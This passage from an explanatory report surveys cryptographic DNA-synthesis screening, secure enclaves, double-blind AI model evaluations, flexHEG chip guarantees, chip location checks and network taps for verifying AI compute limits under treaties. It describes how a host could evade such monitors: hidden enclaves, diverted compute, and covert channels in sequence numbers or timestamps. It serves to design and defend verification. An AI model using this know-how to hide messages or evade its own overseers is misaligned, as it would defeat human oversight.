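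The servers never need to recover the key, though. The first server raises the blinded value, 12, to the power of twice its share and gets 13. The second raises 12 to the power of minus its share and gets 3. The company multiplies the two answers to get 39, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 23, the same result a single keyserver would have returned. The designer can require three or more servers by using a curve instead of the line.

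Baum and colleagues give the example of five servers, any three of which can answer, so screening continues if two fail. They plan to change the key shares regularly, for example every two weeks, so a thief would have to break into three servers between changes. In the version they intended to release, the servers create the key jointly and it never exists on any one machine. The servers also limit how many fragments each user can submit, which prevents anyone from testing guesses in bulk.

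| Party | What it learns |
|---|---|
| Synthesis company | the order, which it has to make, and whether any fragment matched |
| Keyservers | how many fragments the company is checking |
| Database operator | the order's length, any matches, and whether different orders share fragments |
| Enough keyservers acting together, with the database's records | potentially the orders and the hazard list |

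SecureDNA hides an order from the screening service but not from the company that makes the DNA. It improves privacy most for benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in the customer's own laboratory, because nobody outside the laboratory then needs to see the sequence.

The security argument assumes that the servers follow the procedure, even if their operators are curious about the data. A keyserver that returned wrong answers could make a hazard look harmless. Baum and colleagues suggest that keyservers could attach zero-knowledge proofs that they used the right key, and that several copies of the database could vote on each result.

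SecureDNA itself ran all three of the prototype's keyservers, on rented Amazon machines. Splitting the key this way protects much better against an outside hacker than against the operator, so rival governments would presumably want to hold separate shares. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) found that the abstract scheme has rigorous proofs, but the protocols in the working software, which launched in late 2022, lack detailed descriptions and formal models.

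### Speed, false alarms and uptake

The cryptography adds little cost. A prototype built by Baum and colleagues cost about $8,000 a year to run, could screen 10 billion letters of DNA in that time, and checked a typical order faster than most web pages load. They estimate that $50,000 of server hardware would handle several trillion letters a year, enough for all the world's synthesis for five years.

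To measure false alarms, the team screened more than 150,000 sequences (67 million letters) that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made for real customers. SecureDNA flagged 0.91 per cent and denied 0.41 per cent. The team checked the matches by hand and found no random false alarms. Every denied sequence came from the listed hazard or a close relative, and none of the 6 million letters written purely for data storage caused a match.

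That result shows that the software identifies sequences correctly, but it does not show that the customers had done anything wrong. A denial rate of 0.41 per cent corresponds to roughly 600 of the 150,000 sequences, and most if not all of them were probably for legitimate research on viruses and toxins. A match means that the customer needs permission, and somebody still has to check whether the customer has it.

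Sequence screening is known to be weak at detecting redesigned or divided orders. However, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) found that two of four programs detected them reliably and that upgrades improved the other two. Baum and colleagues expect advances in protein design to make screening gradually less effective.

They do not report how many companies use SecureDNA. The 80 per cent estimate covers every kind of screening and measures share of output, so it could leave out many small firms. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) give a target based on the number of companies instead. Their organisation, the funder Sentinel Bio, wants more than 80 per cent of DNA providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, which suggests that fewer do so now.

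### What the law requires

Screening has been mostly voluntary, but on 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy that will require anyone with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that print them, from approved suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers must verify their customers and send every order of 50 letters or more through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, has tested. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that such a screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and a buyer who breaks it can lose federal funding and stay ineligible for up to five years.

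The policy replaces a 2024 framework under which suppliers largely vouched for themselves, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. That seems a substantial improvement, since a company's claim that it screens means little if nobody has tested the screening. But NIST may struggle to do the testing. Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer, welcomed the change but warned that NIST has a lot to do in a short time without guaranteed funding, according to 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*.

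In October 2024, Britain's DSIT published *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024), which sets baseline expectations for companies, customers and owners of benchtop machines. The guidance is voluntary, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 24th October 2024* (2024). Ministers were considering a screening law by August 2026, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

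The European Commission included screening in a biotechnology bill, as the American advocacy group ARI (2026) noted in a briefing. The Commission presented its draft in December 2025, and The Munich Eye's *EU Faces Scrutiny Over Biotech Competitiveness Measures* reported that policymakers were still debating it in July 2026.

### Asking many owners one question

Private matching checks a single item. A government may instead want a statistic that covers many companies, such as the number of orders they refused last month. In federated analysis, each data owner runs an agreed program on its own records and sends only the result to a coordinator, which combines the results.

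In a social media example from Bluemke and colleagues, the governments of the United States, France and New Zealand planned with Twitter and Microsoft to let outside researchers audit the companies' recommendation systems through PySyft. This software, originally written for federated learning (training an AI model on data that stay with their owners), would let the researchers run tests without copying the companies' systems.

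Federated analysis on its own still shows the coordinator each owner's result. A DNA company may not want anyone to know that it refused forty orders in a month, because customers might think it obstructive and officials might think it attracts criminals. Secure multiparty computation lets the owners calculate the total without revealing their individual figures. SecureDNA's keyservers use a form of this computation when they jointly apply a key that no single server holds.

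Suppose companies A, B and C refused 4, 9 and 2 orders. Each company splits its number into three random-looking parts that add up to that number once any hundreds are dropped. For example, A splits 4 into 61, 17 and 26, which add up to 104. Each company keeps one part and sends one to each of the others.

| | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's figure, 4 | 61 | 17 | 26 |
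| B's figure, 9 | 35 | 80 | 94 |
| C's figure, 2 | 48 | 5 | 49 |
| Total, ignoring hundreds | 44 | 2 | 69 |

The companies publish only the bottom row. Its numbers add up to 115, and dropping the hundred gives the true total, 15. Before the companies publish these numbers, B has seen only one part of A's figure, and that part alone could belong to any number.

Similar methods can multiply and compare hidden numbers, so in principle they can carry out any calculation, but the parties have to exchange many more messages. Homomorphic encryption, which calculates directly on encrypted data, needs fewer messages, but Bluemke and colleagues note that it requires heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks. Secure enclaves, which rely on hardware, can also compute on secret data.

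Like commitments and signatures, these methods do not check that the inputs are true. Even a correct total can reveal a secret. A and B can pool their figures, subtract them from the total of 15 and learn that C refused two orders. Hiding the inputs doesn't prevent this, because the information leaks from the answer.

### Why differential privacy cannot find a lone offender

Differential privacy limits this kind of leak with random noise, and its strength depends on a number called ε (epsilon). A procedure satisfies the definition if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set of possible answers R,

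P(answer from D is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(answer from D′ is in R)

where e is about 2.718. With a small ε, the answer would have been almost as likely if any one record had been different, so it reveals little about that record.

For a count, the usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. Changing one record moves the true count by at most 1, and the curve is shaped so that this changes the likelihood of any published answer by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. If companies worldwide refused 400 orders in one month and 600 in the next, the noise would barely affect the comparison. Public-health officials can use the same approach to follow an epidemic without exposing any patient.

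An inspector who is looking for one violator has a different problem. Suppose a query examines a database and either flags a particular laboratory's record or does not. Let D be the database if that record shows a violation, and D′ the same database if the record is innocent. If the query flags innocent records 1 per cent of the time and ε is 1, the definition gives

P(flag a violator) ≤ e¹ × 1% ≈ 2.7%

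The query will therefore miss the violator at least 97 times in 100. Among 10,000 laboratories with one violator, it would also flag about 100 innocent ones. Inspecting 100 laboratories at random would have a 1 per cent chance of finding the violator, so the query is at most 2.7 times as effective as random inspection.

This limit follows from the privacy guarantee, so a better algorithm cannot raise it. Raising it requires weakening the guarantee or accepting more false alarms.

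| ε | Highest chance of flagging a violator, with 1% false alarms | Most that an answer can multiply the odds that a record is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 20% | 20 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 148 |

(The limit in the last row comes from applying the definition to the answer "not flagged".) A query that could reliably find an offender could also, with a single answer, turn a faint suspicion about any laboratory into near certainty. Repeating a weaker query has the same effect, because the values of ε add up. Five queries at ε = 1 give a combined guarantee of only ε = 5.

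The limit applies to one record at a time, so it matters what the parties count as a record. If each order is a record and a weapons programme appears in five of them, the relevant factor at ε = 1 is e⁵, and the programme could be visible. If all of a laboratory's orders together are one record, the 2.7 per cent limit covers the whole programme. A government choosing between the two definitions faces a trade-off, because stronger protection for honest laboratories also protects a dishonest one.

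Finding a lone offender therefore requires a rule that deliberately reveals a match. SecureDNA has such a rule, adds no noise to its answers, and reports a match every time a fragment is on the list. It protects innocent customers by checking only whether fragments are on the list and by keeping secret everything that does not match. Proposals to scan private phones and messages rely on the same kind of rule and have been far more controversial.

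### What happens after a match

In SecureDNA, the company receives one of three verdicts: accepted, alert or denied. If the matching hazard is already public, as every hazard in the database was when Baum and colleagues wrote, the company also receives a picture of where the order matches. The database signs and dates a receipt showing how many fragments it checked and which version of the list it used. The company can use the receipt to defend itself if someone misuses its product.

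A company that makes DNA centrally can treat a denial as advice and investigate the order. A benchtop machine won't make the denied DNA unless the user has an exemption. A researcher who works with a dangerous virus asks the institution's biosafety officer to sign an electronic exemption for it, then proves their identity with a physical security key when ordering. If the exemption covers the match, the order goes through automatically and the system notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal contact.

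Baum and colleagues estimate that fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide would receive an initial denial, which human reviewers could handle. But the work will not be spread evenly. Kevin Esvelt, one of SecureDNA's designers, told Science that the American policy would greatly increase biosafety officers' workload. Review would also become harder if the list included undisclosed hazards, because reviewers might be unable to tell customers what their orders matched.

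Under the American policy, verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they can't resolve. Suppliers must also keep their screening records and customer correspondence for at least eight years. The reports to authorities could stop an attack, but because nearly all matches come from legitimate work, they would also gradually show who is studying which pathogens. Foreign laboratories that buy from American suppliers may dislike that. SecureDNA's designers anticipated such suspicion and took no government money, to preserve the project's international neutrality.

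Firms outside the system are a bigger gap. The American policy does not cover privately funded buyers, and a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. According to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University also pointed out that the policy applies to new benchtop machines but not to the many already in use. The public list of approved suppliers also indirectly identifies those that are not approved. Monrad and colleagues want policies and disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that a bad actor cannot easily tell which companies might let an order through.

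Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, aim to close the gap. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a Senate proposal by Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require screening by every company that sells to American customers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that such a requirement could spread screening abroad without a treaty, since foreign companies would not want to lose those customers. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed a letter calling for legislation, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

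Commercial pressure works on companies, but not on a government that makes DNA for its own weapons programme. SecureDNA relies on the synthesiser's operator wanting to avoid making hazards, and Baum and colleagues accept that software cannot bind an operator who opts out unless the hardware enforces the check. Relying on the operator is reasonable in the DNA trade, where the suspect is usually the customer, but not in arms control, where the suspect is the state being inspected. An inspector could compare a company's screening receipts with the amount of DNA it has sold, but the Biological Weapons Convention provides no inspectors, and a secret state laboratory would have no receipts or sales to compare.

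## Secure enclaves and remote attestation

Anyone who promises to run an agreed program on a computer they control can run a different one instead, just as the owner of a DNA printer can skip the screening. A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated part of a computer, designed to keep the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents. Cloud companies rent enclaves to customers who don't want the provider's staff to see their data. The hardware can also sign a statement identifying the program it is running, a process called remote attestation. In principle, a host and an inspector could agree on a program, each feed it secrets, and receive only the agreed answer.

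Enclaves require far less computation than cryptographic proofs. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) puts the extra computation at under 5 per cent, whereas Anthropic's FlashProve multiplies the computation by 70 to 95. The saving comes from trusting a physical object, so the main question about enclaves is who made it and who can gain access to it.

### From a key in the chip to a released secret

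The procedure has five steps:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the machine starts, it hashes each layer of software before handing control to it. The combined result is the measurement.
3. The other party sends a fresh random number. The chip signs a report containing that number, the measurement and a new public key that the enclave created when it started.
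4. The other party checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer's certificate, that the random number is the one it sent, that the firmware has no known faults, and that the measurement matches the approved program.
5. If everything matches, the other party encrypts its secret data so that only this enclave can open them, and sends them. The processor encrypts whatever the enclave puts in memory, using a key that it destroys when the enclave stops.

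The measurement in step 2 is usually a chain. If H is the hash function, Lₙ is the nth layer of software and Mₙ is the record after that layer, then

Mₙ = H(Mₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ))

Software that loads later can add to the record but cannot restore an earlier value, because that would require reversing the hash. A doctored operating system therefore cannot undo the change it caused in the record before it got control of the machine.

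The hash is useful only if the other party knows which program produces it. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the published source code gets an identical file and therefore the same hash. A single honest person can expose a substituted program by compiling the code and finding that the hashes differ.

### What the signature proves

A valid attestation report shows that a key certified by the manufacturer signed a record of certain software, but not that the software behaves well. The enclave will run an approved program even if that program copies everything it receives, including the secrets, to another server.

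The measurement may also be incomplete, because settings that change how a program behaves can sit outside the part that the chip hashes. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, cites an audit of WhatsApp's enclave design by the security firm Trail of Bits, which found many weaknesses of this kind. The record also describes the machine at start-up, so it would not show changes that someone later made to the software through a flaw in the operating system.

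Careful engineering can reduce these problems, but dependence on the chip maker is harder to remove. Anyone who has a chip's key, or can certify new keys, can sign a report for any program without possessing the chip. The lowest layers of firmware are closed, so nobody outside the company can rebuild them and compare the results. *Double Blind Evals* accepts this dependence but notes that every customer gets the same firmware, so a cloud operator cannot use the firmware to target a particular customer. The security argument is that the operator and the manufacturer would have to collude to cheat a customer. That argument is reasonable for a bank, but a government has to consider whether another government could order both companies to cooperate.

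### Testing a model without handing it over

AI evaluation poses a small version of the inspection problem. A developer does not want to give outsiders a model's weights, and an evaluator does not want to give the developer its test questions, because the developer could train the model on them. In 2024, OpenMined, the non-profit that develops PySyft, worked with the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic to try to solve this.

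Both secrets were stand-ins. According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old and openly published model, instead of one of its own, and the institute supplied five rows of a public biology dataset. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 AI chip.

Each organisation put its real asset on its own server, along with a fake one in the same format. A researcher could write the test code using only the fakes. Both organisations then read the code and the rules for its use, checked the enclave through attestation services run by Microsoft and Nvidia, and signed their approval. The real model and questions were encrypted and sent to the enclave, which ran the code and returned the result to the researcher who had started the test. The enclave then shut down.

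Neither organisation had to show the other its data, but both could read all the code, including the model's architecture. That didn't matter for GPT-2, but a company with a commercial model would want to hide much of that code.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4 per cent. Participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run. They said they would have liked something as simple as the padlock icon in a web browser.

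Two years later, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, reported a test involving real secrets, in which outside evaluators tested a Google DeepMind model without seeing its weights and Google did not see their prompts.

| | 2024 pilot | 2026 pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, already public | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with secret weights |
| Test | five rows of a public dataset | unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons, and a separate set from Singapore's AI Safety Institute |
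| Evaluator | UK AI Safety Institute | AVERI, an American auditing institute, and Singapore's institute |
| Hardware | Nvidia H100 on Microsoft's cloud | one Nvidia H100 on Google's cloud |
| Could both sides inspect all the code? | yes | no |

The last row needs explaining, because OpenMined has a method for keeping code secret too. A company can hide part of its code if the enclave guarantees that the hidden part calls only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The evaluator then doesn't need to read the hidden part. But Gemini's software uses Google's own functions, and rewriting it with open ones would have taken too much engineering. The team told AVERI this, and AVERI went ahead anyway.

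Google also owned the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation reports. AVERI most needed to hide the prompts from Google, whereas a cloud company is usually assumed to have little reason to want its customer's secret. The protection still relied partly on Intel's and Nvidia's hardware, so it was stronger than a promise, but weaker than "double-blind" suggests. Such an arrangement can work between organisations that already cooperate, but two hostile governments would at least need separate machines to verify the reports.

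Whoever launches the enclave can also switch it off, though PySyft gives that party no other special power. A host that expects an unwelcome result could stop the test before it finishes. The parties would have to agree in advance how the inspector may treat an interrupted run.

### Whether enclaves cover many linked chips

A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes. An H100 like the one in the Gemini pilots has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 25 of them. Companies also train such models on many thousands of chips at once. An enclave confined to one chip therefore covers very little of what inspectors would want to check under a treaty on advanced AI.

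Sources disagree on how far the technology has advanced. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes two ways to include AI chips in an enclave, either building the protection into the chip or extending the main processor's enclave to it. Gloria Z reports that Apple and Google mention enclaves on AI chips in the designs of their private AI services. But FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, says current enclaves are typically unsuitable for large-scale training or for running models with several terabytes of weights. In November, *Double Blind Evals* still listed clusters of many machines as the next milestone.

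Nvidia advertises its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 linked AI chips, as protecting data across the whole rack, which would be enough for a model of several terabytes. No published test has yet used such a rack to keep two organisations' secrets from each other, and a large training run spans hundreds of racks. The claim that enclaves have grown from one chip to one rack therefore seems to rest on Nvidia's word, and nobody seems to have shown that they can cover a data centre. Extending enclaves across more chips also creates new ways for secrets to leak. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips in a cluster could reveal how a secret model works.

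### A guarantee processor beside the AI chip

An enclave can attest to one program but not to the rest of the machine. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware, called a flexHEG, that would oversee everything an AI chip does.

The design has two parts. The guarantee processor is a small computer beside the AI chip that monitors how the chip is used and checks this against a set of rules. A secure enclosure surrounds the chip and the processor. If someone tries to open it, the enclosure responds, for example by erasing keys that the chip needs to work. The designs would be open source so that rival governments could examine them.

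A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, considers versions ranging from new firmware for existing chips to custom hardware. It focuses on a design called the Interlock, which gives the guarantee processor direct access to the AI chip's data paths. The guarantee processor could then check the data itself instead of relying on the AI chip's reports.

One possible rule is a metered licence. Suppose each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and its licence covers 10²¹ operations. After about 12 days of continuous work, the guarantee processor would stop the chip until a new licence arrived. A secret training run of 10²⁴ operations would use up 1,000 licences, and the issuer would notice the demand.

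The parties could also update the rules after the chips were installed, which is useful because nobody knows what kind of training will look dangerous in five years. A third report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguishes two kinds of agreement. In the first, the hardware only helps a state prove what it has done. In the second, chips load a common set of signed rules and enforce them automatically.

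The second kind is much stronger but much harder for a government to accept, because whoever can sign new rules can halt another country's data centres. Requiring signatures from several governments would stop any one of them from acting alone, but the parties would still have to decide who oversees the signers.

The enclosure has to withstand attacks by a state's laboratories for as long as the chips remain useful. FlexHEGs are still a proposal, and Gloria Z notes that writers on such mechanisms emphasise how long new hardware takes to develop. Even if flexHEGs worked perfectly, a host would still have older, unprotected chips, so an agreement would need some way to account for those.

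### Checking where a chip is

Location checks promise far less than a flexHEG but are closer to becoming law. They are meant to verify that an exported chip is still where the United States allowed it to go, and many chips are not. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December 2026 that computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled into China.

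The leading method times a signal. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply that proves its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the time of the round trip sets a maximum distance:

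distance ≤ (speed of light × round-trip time) / 2

If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a chip's reply within 4 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but cannot speed it up.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that the location check is accurate to about 20 miles at best. A circle of that radius covers more than 1,200 square miles, so the check can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. This is partly an advantage for structured transparency. The inspector learns roughly which region the chip is in, which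 is what the claim is about, but the location is too imprecise to be much help in targeting a missile.

The method also cannot show who is using the chip. A company in China can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia whose chips have never moved. The US Commerce Department addressed this separately in November 2026 with rules on remote access. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

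A location check also depends on the secret key inside the chip. If someone copied the key, a device in Malaysia could respond in place of a chip in China. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by physical quirks of its hardware instead. The method re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small tests.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) cautiously favours timed signals, with physical inspections to follow up on leads. It expects them to make smuggling more expensive and warns that their shortcomings have had too little attention. It also recommends that a certified third party run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

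### What the law and Nvidia's products require

As of early December 2026, no American law requires location checks. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require them in some form. A House committee passed a version in March 2026, and by 18 November lawmakers were negotiating over it as part of the annual defence bill, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

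That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Options include timed signals and "periodic" on-site audits. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can remove anything incriminating before they arrive. The objection seems right, and short-notice inspection is the obvious remedy.

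The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the required checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

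Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, monitors more than 100,000 chips. On 30 November the company said it would require non-American "neoclouds", firms that rent out AI chips, to use it. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), Commerce Department auditors could then verify the chips' identity and location. Voltgrid News found no start date and no statement of what happens to firms that refuse. It also repeats a report that the tool's signed statements work only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips. The pilots showed that the older H100 can also produce attestations, so the restriction presumably comes from the tool.

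These checks serve a buyer and a regulator who both accept the manufacturer's authority, but China does not accept it. On 31 July 2025 its cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that the company's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely, according to a report quoted in Bruce Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025). Supporters of the Chip Security Act have tried to calm such fears. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause saying that the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch. But a flexHEG that enforced treaty rules automatically would contain something very like a kill switch, so supporters cannot promise that a chip is impossible to stop from abroad and also rely on it to enforce a limit.

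### A host that owns the building

Gloria Z makes the best case for using enclaves in a treaty anyway, in a post written for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt development of superintelligent AI. The post does not necessarily represent MIRI's view. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already run private AI services in enclaves and publish material that lets outsiders check them. An inspector could request the same attestations that users' phones receive, and confirm that a data centre's software logs every run or refuses certain requests, without reading anybody's conversations. Companies would pay for most of the development because their customers want privacy.

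Attestation cannot show an inspector everything a machine is running, because each attestation covers one enclave and the same machine can host a second that the first cannot detect. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the host diverts 1 per cent of that capacity, it needs 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to complete 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in a treaty that MIRI has proposed. Every attestation it gives the inspector in that time could be genuine. The same diversion would take more than three years to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, so how much this gap matters depends heavily on where the parties set the limit.

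An inspector could look for the missing work in the chips' performance counters, which record how busy each part of the processor is. But those counters can also reveal secrets from inside an enclave, so the trade-off between transparency and security exists even within a single chip.

Researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken current enclaves. This risk is manageable in a commercial cloud because enclaves were designed mainly to stop dishonest administrators working through software, and locked cages and cameras keep most people away from the machines. Under a treaty, however, the host owns the cages and employs the guards. It can keep a chip in a laboratory for months, damage a few hundred while learning how to open one, and use what it learns on the rest.

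The consequences of a broken enclave depend on whose secrets it holds. If a host breaks an enclave that runs an agreed check on the host's own records, it learns nothing new, but it may be able to forge the result. If the enclave also holds an inspector's secrets, such as a list of hazards or a set of test questions, the host can also read those. Inspectors should therefore be more cautious about putting their own secrets into a host's machine than the 2026 pilots might suggest.

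The chip maker's nationality creates a separate problem. If American inspectors check a Chinese data centre full of Nvidia chips, they may trust the signatures, but China will suspect that the chips report more than the treaty allows. If Chinese inspectors check an American data centre, they have to believe that Washington could never persuade an American company to certify a false key. Gloria Z concludes that relying only on manufacturers from one country is probably unacceptable.

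The post suggests spreading trust over several keys, much as Simmons wanted each party to contribute its own signing channel to a seismometer. The post describes open chip designs, some of which are already in commercial products, as more promising. Both sides could inspect an open design for hidden functions, but they would still need to confirm that the factory had followed it.

Gloria Z thinks most of the security flaws can be fixed and urges more work on enclaves. The AViD workshop's summary is more doubtful when states are involved. It says that attestations mainly from hardware inside an adversary's data centre will probably not be enough on their own, and suggests adding enclosures that detect tampering and measurements that do not depend on the host's chips.

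## Checking AI data centres from outside the chips

Measurements that do not depend on the host's chips must come from the cables, power supply and building around them. Most proposals for such measurements aim to enforce limits on training very large AI models.

Supporters of these limits want to act before a dangerous model exists, because developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do and a trained model is easy to copy. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) mentions two worries behind existing and possible rules: that people will misuse powerful models, and that autonomous AI agents will pursue aims their makers did not intend. Training the most advanced models also takes many thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can look for.

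A government that limits only its own companies risks falling behind. Cankaya and colleagues quote a 2025 interview in which US Vice President JD Vance was unsure about pausing dangerous AI development, partly because China might not pause too.

Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, describes a way to check such limits in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft. The draft assumes the worst case, in which the host and the inspector are each a government acting together with all its companies. Each has the world's best hackers, and neither trusts a processor that the other side made.

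But both sides would lose a great deal if caught cheating, so detection can deter them without being certain, as in Coe and Vaynman's model. Unlike a thief who can keep attacking a bank's network after a thousand failures, a treaty cheat loses if caught once. Random checks can therefore deter a host even if each one would probably miss the violation.

### From a cable to a verdict

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use taps to keep records and meet legal requirements. Cankaya argues in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers could add taps to any AI data centre without waiting years for new chips.

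The process is easiest to follow with a single question that a customer sends to a chatbot:

1. The question enters a group of AI chips through a cable with a tap on it, and the answer leaves the same way. The group has no other connection to the outside.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in batches and sends only the hashes to the inspector, as commitments to what passed along the cable.
3. The host stores the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of what each batch contained.
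4. Later, the inspector picks some batches at random. The host sends the stored traffic for those batches to an isolated auditing room inside its own data centre, which both sides monitor.
5. Computers in the room check the traffic against the hashes, rerun the model on the question and compare the result with the recorded answer. They also check that the model is on an approved list and that the customer was not using it for something the agreement bans.
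6. The room releases only an agreed verdict. If everything matches, this could be just the hashes of the batches it checked.

The tap has fixed circuits and runs no software, so hackers have very little to attack. It does not timestamp its hashes, because the last digits of a precise timestamp could carry a hidden message. Instead, each side records when the hashes arrive.

The auditing room holds at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party. All of them receive the same data, and nothing leaves the room unless their results agree.

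A chip fast enough to rerun a large model is too complicated for anyone to confirm that it hasn't been sabotaged. Each party therefore pairs its fast chips with a small, simple processor of its own. The small processor sends the fast chip the question but not the recorded answer, then compares the two answers itself. A sabotaged chip can't fake a match because it never receives the recorded answer.

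A host that cannot produce traffic matching a hash has failed the check. Other failures are ambiguous. When a rerun gives a different answer, the host may have lied, or a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit. When the computers in the room give different answers, nothing comes out, but a sabotaged machine could trigger this to leak a single bit to its maker. Cankaya suggests a quota for such faults, with an investigation if they exceed it, but leaves open how the parties would tell an accident from malice.

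### How many records to check

If a fraction f of the records is false and the inspector checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Each check has a 1 − f chance of picking a true record, so the chance that all n checks pick true records is (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Share of records that are false | Checks needed for a 99% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 459 |
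| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,050 |
| 1 in a million | about 4.6 million |

The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so 4,603 checks work as well for a trillion records as for a million.

Cankaya expects an automated system to screen millions of workloads a day, so even the last row may be feasible. Accidental errors are probably the bigger obstacle. If faulty hardware causes one innocent record in a million to fail, a search of 4.6 million records would produce four or five false alarms for the parties to dispute.

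The formula also assumes that cheating leaves a false record. If a host ran a secret job inside the monitored group and sent nothing out, the inspector would have no record of it to sample. The host gains little from such a job unless the results eventually get out, so the design depends on controlling every way results could leave the group.

### A gateway without a shared processor

Cankaya and colleagues propose placing a gateway where a data centre connects to the outside world. It hashes all traffic and removes places where a host could hide messages.

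Simmons found that a missile sensor could hide a silo number in the random part of a signature. Internet traffic can hide secrets in a similar way. For example, every ordinary internet connection starts from an arbitrary sequence number. A host could choose these numbers to encode a secret, and the inspector would see nothing wrong because any number is valid.

The gateway replaces the numbers with random ones that the two sides generate together in a "coin flip." Setting them by a fixed rule would also close this channel, but an attacker who could predict them could hijack the connection. In the usual form of the coin flip, each side picks a random number and sends the other a commitment to it. They then reveal the numbers and add them, keeping only the last few digits. The result is random as long as at least one side chose at random, and the commitments prevent either side from changing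 its number after seeing the other's.

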